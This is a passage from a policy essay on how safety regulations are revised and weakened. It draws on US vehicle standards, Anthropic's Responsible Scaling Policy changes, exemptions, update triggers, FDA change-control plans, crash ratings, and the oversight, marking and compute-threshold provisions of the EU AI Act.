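NHTSA still thought airbags worked. It had expected carmakers to put them in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

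State Farm, a large car insurer, and an insurers' association sued. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the repeal "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have stopped accepting them and required airbags. Justice White wrote for the Court, "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option." NHTSA had also failed to explain why it did not require automatic belts that owners could not detach. All nine justices agreed that it had to address both alternatives.

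Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. An ordinary belt takes effort to fasten, while an automatic one stays fastened unless someone disconnects it. The five reasoned that habit would therefore favor the automatic belt, at least among people who already wore belts sometimes. The other four justices found NHTSA's explanation on this point adequate.

The carmakers' association had argued that courts should review a repeal as leniently as a refusal to write a rule. The Court disagreed, because the law treats establishing and revoking a safety standard alike. An agency that reverses itself must give a "reasoned analysis" of the change, which in practice means addressing the evidence that supported the old rule and considering obvious ways to fix the rule instead of dropping it.

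This burden is limited. An agency may repeal a rule because its benefits are uncertain, as long as it explains how the evidence supports that conclusion. White also accepted that a repeal may be easier to justify than a new rule, since it may impose fewer costs. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without reinstating the old requirement, and NHTSA issued a new version in 1984. According to a Justice Department brief, carmakers had to phase in automatic protection over four years starting in September 1986, about five years later than under the 1977 rule.

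Airbags have since saved thousands of lives. The ruling probably helped save some of them, though carmakers might eventually have adopted airbags without it. The Court's review prevented a careless repeal, but it did not improve the restored rule's unbelted crash test, which encouraged dangerously forceful airbags.

### How many lives the standards have saved

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019.

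Kahane (2004), in *Lives Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, explains the method behind NHTSA's earlier estimates with a hypothetical example in which 1,000 unbelted drivers die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology.

| Device added | Reduction in remaining deaths | Deaths left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 |
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1 percent | 879 |
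| Lap and shoulder belt, worn by every driver | 42 percent | 510 |
| Airbag | 25.3 percent | 381 |

NHTSA does this calculation in reverse. It starts with the deaths that police recorded in modern cars, such as the 381 in the last row, and removes one device at a time to estimate how many people would have died without any of them. The percentages come from comparing crashes of cars of the same model built just before and just after it received each device. The newest estimate also relies on NHTSA's evaluations of individual devices.

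The total appears to include equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. Simons and colleagues estimate the rules' share by looking at how many cars had a device before NHTSA proposed to require it. If 30 percent had it then and all cars had it later, they attribute the other 70 percent to the rule. By this method, the rules account for about 63 percent of the monetary benefits. If the same share applies to deaths prevented, the rules prevented roughly 540,000 deaths. That estimate could be too high, because some carmakers would have added the devices anyway, or too low, because some early voluntary equipment may not have met the final standard.

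Seat belts accounted for about 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012 in an earlier NHTSA estimate, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Belts work only when people wear them, so state belt laws and public campaigns deserve part of the credit.

Estimates of the deaths prevented by traffic safety measures can vary widely with the method used. FairWarning's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports that the epidemiologist Leon Robertson put the total at 5.8 million from 1968 to 2015. That is almost ten times an earlier government figure for a similar period. Robertson included measures such as drunk driving enforcement, and calculated that without government policies the country would probably have had hundreds of thousands of traffic deaths a year.

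Simons and colleagues put the benefits of the safety equipment at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. NHTSA has an interest in showing that its own rules work, but the equipment would still be worth its cost if they had overstated the benefits tenfold.

Such large benefits can coexist with long delays in particular rules. NHTSA expected its stronger roof standard to save 135 lives a year, about a third of one percent of the 2019 total. Delaying a rule of that size by ten years would lose 1,350 lives and barely change the overall figure. The estimates show how much harm a careless repeal could do, but not that slow procedures produced the benefits.

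### A safety policy that a company can change alone

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. This voluntary policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if its models became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide that protection.

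On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer implied this. The new version kept existing protections but turned some of the company's stricter future commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals, as well as a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, which weakened the public case for action. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible without help from governments or competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

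In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

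Their overall view of the new policy became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better to admit real constraints than to retain a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new reports. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day as the new policy, acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

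Anthropic explained its decision publicly and discussed the alternative of defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. In that respect it did better than NHTSA in 1981. But it did not have to take public comments first, and no court reviews whether its reasons are adequate. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

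Some of these revisions corrected real problems. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. But a company can narrow a commitment just as easily. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic revised the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of such theft added little to the relevant risks.

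A voluntary policy can also become stricter overnight. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as the current one. Starting the pause had not required an amendment, and ending it probably would not either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes something firmer, legislation that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators and limit the pace of AI development (Amodei, 2026).

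The policy also shows that a commitment can encourage investment without being permanent. Anthropic says the need to comply led it to develop better filters for dangerous content. The requirement only had to last until those filters were ready.

### Whether procedure slows both directions equally

The same legal test applies to adopting and repealing a vehicle standard, but the practical effects differ. The rule on automatic protection changed direction several times.

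| Decision | Time to decide | Effect on new cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1976: suspend the requirement | June to December | No automatic protection required |
| 1977: restore it | Within months of a new transportation secretary taking office | Required from the 1982 model year |
| 1981: postpone it for large cars | February to April | First deadline moved to September 1982 |
| 1981: rescind it | April to October | No automatic protection required |
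| 1984: restore it | The year after the Court's ruling | Phase-in from September 1986 |

The government could decide to strengthen or weaken the rule within about a year. But carmakers need years to design and build new equipment, while they can stop planning for it immediately. The 1981 repeal stood for only 20 months before the Supreme Court rejected it, yet it contributed to a delay of about five years. So although the same legal test applied to strengthening and weakening the rule, procedure gave less protection against weakening than that test suggests.

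Opponents of a repeal also need someone willing to pay for a lawsuit. In *State Farm*, insurers had money at stake because they pay for injuries. A rule may be easier to remove if the people it protects have no such ally.

An agency can also weaken a rule without repealing it. NHTSA's proposal to postpone the automatic emergency braking deadline would leave the requirement in the code but give automakers two more years to meet it. Granting many exemptions can have a similar effect, although a cap on the number of exempt cars, like the one that would have applied to the adaptive headlamp exemptions, keeps any loss of safety small.

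A small concession can lead to the loss of an entire safety rule. The first automatic belts that NHTSA approved could not be detached. It later allowed detachable ones at a manufacturer's request, after being assured they would be just as safe. When nearly every carmaker chose them, NHTSA used their weakness as its reason for rescinding the whole requirement.

Weak enforcement is harder to challenge in court than a repeal. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. An agency that wants to relax a rule may therefore find it safer to stop checking compliance than to propose a repeal. The public may not notice, because the rule's text stays the same.

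### The cases nobody studies

Adaptive headlamps became a well-known example of regulatory delay because approving them took so long. Standards that committees update on time rarely attract studies or news stories, and this selection bias makes revision look slower than it usually is.

Suppose regulators make 100 revisions, of which 90 take 3 years and 10 take 15 years, for an average of 4.2 years. If researchers write about eight of the slow revisions and five of the quick ones, the average in their studies is 10.4 years. Together, the studies would overstate how long revisions usually take, even if each one were accurate.

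Other missing cases bias the evidence in different directions. An agency may decide not to propose a harmful repeal because it expects to lose in court, and this benefit of procedure leaves almost no record. An agency may also give up on a useful new rule for the same reason, as OSHA may have done with its exposure limits after it lost in court in 1992.

To build a fair sample, researchers would start with a list chosen before they knew how long each change took. Kahane's 2004 review of 19 vehicle standards could be a starting point, because it describes their history and the effectiveness of many devices. But it covers devices that reached American cars, so it would miss any better safeguard that a rule kept out. Researchers would need to add every petition to change those standards, including those NHTSA denied, and devices that other countries approved first.

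A study would measure each safeguard's replacement lag, the time from when the evidence for replacing it became good enough to when it was replaced. People who don't know how the case ended should choose the starting date, because a long delay can make early evidence look stronger than it was. Safeguards still awaiting replacement should stay in the sample as unfinished cases, because dropping them would remove some of the longest delays.

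The sample should also include every attempt to weaken or postpone the same standards, with an estimate of the lives at stake in each. Researchers could then compare the harm from late improvements with the harm that procedure prevented. To estimate how much procedure contributed to either, they would need to compare these cases with similar safeguards under rules that are easier to change, such as voluntary standards or another country's laws.

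## Rule designs that let a better technique in

Slow revision of a rule does less harm when a better technique can become lawful without a change to the rule. Someone still has to judge whether the technique is safe, and rule designs differ mainly in who makes that judgment and when.

### Performance rules

A performance rule does not have to be amended to allow a new technique that can pass its test. The rule therefore depends more on the test and on the people who run it. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns against treating such rules as a panacea and advises regulators to examine closely how they would enforce each alternative.

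*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015) uses Volkswagen's diesel cars as its main warning about performance-based rules. American rules limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit and left the technique to the manufacturer. However, laboratories measured emissions on a fixed driving cycle, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognized the test and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. A rule that named a particular device would probably not have caught this, because the cars had the necessary equipment. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

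New Zealand's leaky buildings show what can happen when the checks are weak. In the early 1990s the country replaced detailed local building rules with a national performance code. The code required outer walls to keep out water that could damage the building, but did not specify how. Builders could follow a published solution or use an equivalence clause to propose their own. Either the local council or a private certifier hired by the owner checked the plans and the work.

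Many builders then put up houses with smooth plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain. Rain entered through small cracks and stayed behind the cladding. Around the same time, a revised timber standard allowed untreated pine frames, which rot quickly when wet. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

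The code's goal was not the problem, since the leaking walls violated it. But the code required a building's structure to last at least 50 years, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a new wall whether it will. By the time the rot appeared, many of the builders had gone out of business. The government responded by tightening checks, bringing back treated timber, and requiring drainage gaps in riskier designs. A flexible rule can therefore let in a worse technique as easily as a better one if nobody can measure the result before people depend on it.

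### Management-based rules

Regulators can also require firms to write their own plans for managing risks that are hard to test. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They argue that the rules work best when firms differ from one another and the government has trouble measuring results. A fish processor, for example, has to identify where contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records. If it finds a better way to kill bacteria, it can change its plan without waiting for the government to change the rule.

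Some evidence suggests that planning requirements work. The economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those in states with mandatory pollution planning cut their toxic releases more than plants in other states. The effect seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because firms made the easy improvements first.

UN Regulation 155 applies the same idea to vehicle cybersecurity. An approval authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing security risks, then checks how the company applied it to each type of vehicle. Under such a rule, a carmaker can replace a weak encryption algorithm without an amendment. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a security consultant, says that besides watching someone try to hack the car, the examiner needs to know how the company chose what to test, what it did about the findings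 and whether the repairs worked.

This kind of assessment takes more skill than reading a number off an instrument, and NCC Group says British certification agencies have a significant shortage of cybersecurity skills. The company sells help with such assessments, but New Zealand's experience supports its concern. Without capable examiners, a management-based rule may produce good paperwork but little improvement in safety.

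The essay also warns about convenient measures. Developers of driverless cars in California report how often a human has to take over, and some boast about long distances between takeovers. A company can improve the figure by testing on easier roads or by changing what it counts as a safety-critical takeover.

### The American vehicle exemption

Part 555 of the US vehicle regulations allows NHTSA to temporarily exempt vehicles from the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The manufacturer has to show that the exemption serves the public interest and meets one of four legal grounds, which NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) sets out.

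| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | It tried in good faith to comply, and made no more than 10,000 vehicles in the past year | Three years |
| New safety feature | The feature is innovative and at least as safe as the standard requires | 2,500 vehicles a year for two years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not reduce safety unreasonably | 2,500 vehicles a year for two years |
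| Equal overall safety | The whole vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets every standard | 2,500 vehicles a year for two years |

The last ground is more flexible than the second because a manufacturer can offset a weakness in one part of the vehicle with a strength in another. It is also harder to prove because NHTSA has to compare different kinds of risk.

Decisions have been slow, and the refused headlamp requests were not the only ones to wait for years.

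| Request | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2018 | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Nuro, delivery vehicle with no seats | October 23, 2018 | Granted February 11, 2020, after almost 16 months |
| Ford, self-driving vehicles | 2021 | Withdrawn |
| General Motors, second request | 2022 | Withdrawn in October 2024 |
| Zoox, robotaxi without manual controls | August 22, 2025 | Granted July 30, 2026, after just over 11 months |

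The dates for General Motors come from Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025), those for Ford from Reuters' *U.S. Agency Proposes to Streamline Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews*, and those for Nuro from the law firm Hogan Lovells (2020). Nuro's vehicle had a top speed of 25 mph and carried goods but no people. NHTSA still took almost 16 months to waive three requirements for it, including one for mirrors.

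In a letter to manufacturers, NHTSA (2025) admitted that it had designed the exemption process for traditional vehicles. Reviewers kept asking for more information and struggled to write fixed conditions for software that would keep changing. NHTSA promised to decide most petitions "within months rather than years". It had tried to speed up the process before by dropping a requirement to confirm that a petition was complete before publishing it for comment. General Motors' second petition still ended without a decision.

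Under the new approach, NHTSA first decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to operate under narrow conditions, then widens or tightens those conditions through what it calls operational authorizations. Zoox's exemption waives parts of eight standards until July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, trained staff must be available remotely at all times, and the cars may not operate in bad weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

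Zoox had first tried to avoid the exemption process by certifying that its vehicles already met the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. Just Auto reports that the agency closed the investigation in 2025 after granting a separate exemption for demonstrations. One successful commercial application is not enough to show that the new process is faster, especially since NHTSA already knew the vehicle.

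The cap on the number of exempt vehicles limits what NHTSA can learn from an exemption. If 2,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 125 million miles. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so ordinary cars would be involved in about 1.5 deaths over that distance. A robotaxi fleet that was twice as dangerous would still have about a 5 percent chance of finishing the year without a death. NHTSA therefore has to rely on less serious crashes and other warning signs, which makes the monthly reports important.

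Regulators can also keep granting exemptions instead of changing the rule. A manufacturer can apply for renewal every two years, and Part 555 does not oblige NHTSA to amend the standard it has waived. In this case NHTSA does plan to amend most of the waived standards, and its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary after that. The agency has also funded a three-year, $5 million project with an SAE affiliate to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving. Congress has moved more slowly. A House committee approved a vehicle bill in 2026 without any major provisions on automated vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

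### The European route for new technologies

The EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, links exemptions to new rules more closely. A manufacturer whose technology conflicts with an existing requirement can apply to a national approval authority with test results showing at least equivalent safety and environmental protection. The authority can approve the vehicle provisionally for its own country, and other member states may accept that approval. The European Commission then decides whether to authorize approval for the whole EU.

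An authorized approval lasts at least 36 months, and the Commission can limit the number of vehicles. The Commission must also start adapting the requirement that blocked the technique. The first manufacturer's evidence can therefore help open the market to its competitors, whereas an American exemption covers only the company that applied.

The European process has more decision-makers, and any of them can slow it down. But a carmaker with provisional approval in one country can start selling a new kind of mirror or lamp there while it waits for the Commission's decision, with no fixed cap of 2,500 vehicles. It loses that approval if the Commission refuses.

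### Update triggers

An update trigger forces a regulator to decide on a change by a set date or after a set event. Congress created one for all-terrain vehicles (ATVs) in 2008, when it ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to make the industry's ATV standard mandatory. Whenever the industry revises that standard, the U.S. Code (2010) gives the CPSC 120 days to propose adopting the changes that are reasonably related to safe performance. The agency then has another 180 days to issue the final rule.

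| Edition | CPSC receives notice | Proposal | Final rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | June 14, 2017 | After 91 days | After 258 days | January 1, 2019 |
| 2023 | March 21, 2023 | After 128 days | After 308 days | January 1, 2025 |

The dates come from *Final Rule to Amend 16 C.F.R. part 1420* (Pollitzer and House, 2018) and CPSC's *Standard for All-Terrain Vehicles* (2024). CPSC published its 2023 proposal about a week late but took exactly 180 days to finish the rule. It had also adopted the 2010 edition in February 2012. In August 2026, the federal ATV rule still cited the newest edition, while NHTSA's rule for warning triangles cited a salt spray test from 1964.

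The trigger works quickly partly because the CPSC can adopt a revision without making the findings it needs for a safety standard of its own. The 2017 edition required brake lights on adult ATVs, and critics objected that the agency's evidence included only 13 rear-end collisions. Pollitzer and House replied that the law required the CPSC to adopt any revision reasonably related to safe performance, whether or not the collisions proved that brake lights worked.

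The CPSC can still reject part of a new edition. The 2023 edition would have let manufacturers supply the owner's manual only in electronic form. The agency proposed keeping the requirement for a paper manual because some riders might otherwise never see the safety instructions. But it accepted the removal of a limit on tire pressure after concluding that this would not harm safety. A trigger speeds up changes that relax a standard as well as those that tighten it, so someone at the agency has to read each edition carefully.

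The law sets no deadline for the industry committee, which took six or seven years to produce each of the last two editions. In May 2015, the CPSC asked it to consider brake lights and reflectors. The committee published requirements for both in June 2017, and they became mandatory in January 2019. The legal change took less than nine months of that time. Tests for fuel leaks, which can cause fires, did not enter the standard until 2023.

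Congress wrote a stronger update rule for infant products such as swings than for ATVs. A revised standard becomes law 180 days after the CPSC receives notice, unless the agency finds that it does not improve safety and keeps the old one. An overworked agency therefore cannot block an improvement by doing nothing, as it can under the ATV law. The rule also gives a private committee more influence over the law, which was the objection to automatic updates of vehicle standards.

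Reason Foundation's *Keeping Auto Safety Regulations Current In a Rapidly Evolving Technology Landscape* proposes giving NHTSA a trigger like the one for ATVs. Earlier bills in Congress would have given the government 90 or 120 days to respond when SAE revised its definitions of driving automation. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How to Update Federal Auto Safety Rules* contains a draft version that would cover every outside standard in the vehicle rules.

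The workload would be much larger than for ATVs. NHTSA's list contains about 110 documents from outside publishers. If the publishers revised each one every five years, NHTSA would have to make about 22 decisions a year, many of them about cement, paint or rust. A trigger limited to standards that affect an important safeguard would make better use of its staff. Such a trigger would have helped little with adaptive headlamps, because NHTSA disagreed with SAE's test and could have rejected it within the deadline.

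### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a decision because the rule or permission ends unless someone renews it. NHTSA originally set the gentler airbag test to expire in September 2001. In 1998 Congress kept it in force until NHTSA had finished the rule on advanced airbags. The extension avoided a gap between the two tests, but it also shows how easily a deadline can move when the replacement isn't ready.

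Expiry is safer for a temporary permission than for a basic duty to protect people. When a Part 555 exemption ends, the manufacturer has to build vehicles that meet the ordinary standard. If the brake standard expired during a dispute over its replacement, carmakers would have no federal braking requirement. A rule could avoid this by setting an expiry date for the named technique or test while keeping the required safety result permanent.

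### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get specified future changes approved when they first submit a device, by including a "predetermined change control plan". Without such a plan, retraining the software can require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress explicitly authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

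The plan has three parts. The first describes each change the manufacturer expects to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

Suppose a hospital monitor uses AI to predict that a patient's condition will worsen, and it warns staff about 90 percent of the patients who do get worse. The manufacturer expects to reduce false alarms by retraining it on data from more hospitals. Its plan could require the retrained version, when tested on a separate set of patients, to detect at least 90 percent of those who get worse, overall and within each age group, and to raise fewer false alarms than before. The manufacturer can release a version that meets these requirements without another FDA review, but it cannot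 use the plan to release one that detects only 88 percent.

One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in 2020, before the law mentioned these plans. By mid-2025 the agency had listed more than 1,200 AI devices, most of them authorized before the final guidance appeared. It is too early to tell how often manufacturers will use the plans or how much time the plans will save.

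The plans work for improvements that a manufacturer can predict, not for techniques that nobody had thought of at the time of approval. The device must also keep its intended use, so a company cannot use a plan to turn a heart monitor into a cancer test. If the test is weak, the device could get worse in ways the test doesn't measure. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one changed later under the plan. This limits the gradual decline that can occur when each new device is compared with the last.

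### Ratings above the legal minimum

Safety ratings can encourage a new safeguard without making it compulsory. Euro NCAP, a European program supported by governments, motoring organizations and insurers, crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. It now makes major changes to its tests every three years, with new versions in 2023 and 2026 and another planned for 2029. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States has no fixed schedule but changes its award requirements almost every year.

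Safety ratings can reward an improvement years before the law requires it. Euro NCAP began giving credit for automatic emergency braking in 2014, eight years before the EU required it on new car models. IIHS began rating roof strength in March 2009, two months before NHTSA issued a stricter version of its roof standard. The top IIHS rating required a roof to withstand four times the car's weight, while the new NHTSA standard required three times.

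IIHS can act faster because it does not have to justify a test in court or show that every manufacturer can pass. But a carmaker can accept a low rating and keep selling the car, so a rating scheme also needs a legal minimum to protect people who buy that car.

Manufacturers can also design for the rating. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. IIHS added passenger-side ratings soon afterward. Unlike Volkswagen, which deliberately broke the law, these carmakers broke no rule, but the remedy in both cases was to measure something the manufacturers had not prepared for.

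A rating can't help a technique that the law prohibits, so even the highest rating would not let an American carmaker replace the mirror with a camera. Ratings also depend on buyers who can choose between products and care about the difference, which is more likely for family cars than for hospital alarms.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the cases above, not measurements.

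| Design | Speed for a new technique | Proof required | Risk of weakening protection | Regulator skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance rule | Immediate if it passes the existing test | A test result | High if the test is predictable or misses long-term harm | Moderate to run the test, high to design it |
| Management-based rule | As fast as the firm can revise its plan | A reasoned plan and evidence that the firm follows it | High if examiners check only paperwork | High |
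| Exemption | About 11 to 16 months for the two grants to Nuro and Zoox | Equivalent safety and public interest | Low while caps and conditions hold | High for each application |
| Update trigger | About 8 to 10 months after a new ATV edition | A reasonable connection with safety | Moderate, since a new edition can relax requirements | Moderate, but the workload grows with the number of standards |
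| Expiry date | Depends on whether a replacement is ready | Whatever the renewal or replacement requires | High if a basic duty expires, low if only a permission does | Moderate |
| Pre-approved change plan | Immediate for a listed change that passes its tests | Test methods and limits agreed in advance | Low to moderate, depending on the tests | High at first approval, lower afterward |
| Rating above a legal minimum | Euro NCAP revises every three years, IIHS almost every year | A test the rating body trusts | Low, because the legal minimum stays in force | Low for the regulator, high for the rating body |

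## AI safeguards that rules already contain

The European Union's AI Act and a Chinese national standard for generative AI both contain safeguards but fix very different things. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly sets goals and leaves the techniques to other documents. The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, even specifies how many keywords a developer's filter should contain. The table sorts their main requirements by the five levels at which a rule can fix something.

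| Level | EU AI Act | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People can effectively oversee high-risk systems | Models refuse extreme questions and answer all others |
| Measured performance | None for high-risk systems | At least 90 percent of sampled output is free of listed risks |
| Management process | Risk management and a plan for monitoring systems after sale | Staff training, complaint handling, reassessment after major updates |
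| Named technique | A human overseer, marking of AI output, adversarial testing of the largest models | Keyword lists |
| Test method | Left to standards, most of them unfinished | Question banks with minimum sizes and pass marks |

As under other management-based rules, the provider of a high-risk system can put a better filter in its risk management plan without an amendment to the Act, but it cannot decide that its system no longer needs a human overseer.

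### A human overseer

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) use this phrase in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* to show how open-ended the requirements are. Each provider has to work out what counts as effective oversight for its own product.

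Providers can choose the method of oversight, but a person has to carry it out. If a second AI system became better than people at catching a loan model's mistakes, the provider could add it but would still have to design the loan model for human supervision. Similarly, American carmakers can add cameras but still have to fit mirrors.

Only the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, can rewrite this duty. The Act lets the Commission amend some provisions through delegated acts (rules it makes under a power granted by the legislature), but not the provisions on human oversight or marking.

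The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the oversight duty unchanged but lets the Commission limit it for AI in products such as medical devices, where another EU law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the cases. This resembles an equivalence clause, but it compares one law with another, so a manufacturer cannot use it to get its own technique accepted.

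### Marking AI output

Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to comply.

The Act requires marking but leaves the choice of technique to codes of practice. Companies and other interested parties draw up these codes with the Commission's encouragement. The Commission assesses whether following a code is enough to comply. If it finds a code inadequate, it can set common rules itself in an implementing act, a binding measure that spells out how to apply a law.

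A marking technique could therefore become binding without a vote in Parliament. Until one does, a company with a better watermark can use it as long as its output meets the Act's requirement. After that, the company might have to wait for the Commission to change the common rules, though the Commission could probably do so faster than the legislature could revise the Act.

### The compute threshold

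General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. All providers of these models have some duties, mainly to document the models and respect copyright. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, attack them in adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering.

The Act identifies these models partly by how much computation went into training them. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a model is presumed to fall into the category when its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic.

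The threshold is easy to check but can go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations one year would take about 7 × 10²⁴ the next, putting it below the threshold even though it was just as capable. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, because it lets more developers train models above the threshold.

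The Act accounts for both problems. The Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can add other measures of capability. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its number of users, its scalability or the tools it can use. An outdated threshold therefore doesn't necessarily exclude a dangerous model.

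To change the number, the Commission consults experts, adopts a delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three. The change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. They can also revoke it at any time.

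This is much faster than amending the Act, but weaker than the American update trigger for all-terrain vehicles, because the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to review the threshold and decide whether it needs changing.

### Standards that are late and a code that fills the gap

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's broad requirements into steps that a provider can follow and an inspector can check. A provider may use a different technique, but it then has no presumption of conformity and has to prove that it meets the requirements.

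Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed standards, or the European Commission's own specifications, that cover all the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer with a better technique that no standard covers may have to pay an outside assessor. The standards could therefore make a technique hard to replace even if the Act never mentions it.

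Most of these standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two organizations missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others were still in development.

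The harmonised standards are late mainly because the Commission set a short deadline, allowing less than two years for drafting. At the average speed of 2024, a standard requested in May 2023 would appear in the Official Journal around September 2027 if experts wrote it in Europe, and around the end of 2028 if they based it on ISO or IEC work.

AI standards are also unusually hard to write. The Commission wants requirements that an inspector can verify objectively. As an example of the detail involved, Pouget and Zuhdi cite its specification for medical tests, such as those for HIV, which sets out how many experiments to run, who should run them, what to record and what score a test must reach. Engineers can check ordinary software piece by piece in a similar way, but they can learn how most machine learning systems behave only by testing the whole system. The Commission's research center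 examined eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for detail and maturity.

Committee members were also reluctant to decide how much discrimination or loss of privacy is acceptable, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that such decisions belong to the democratic process.

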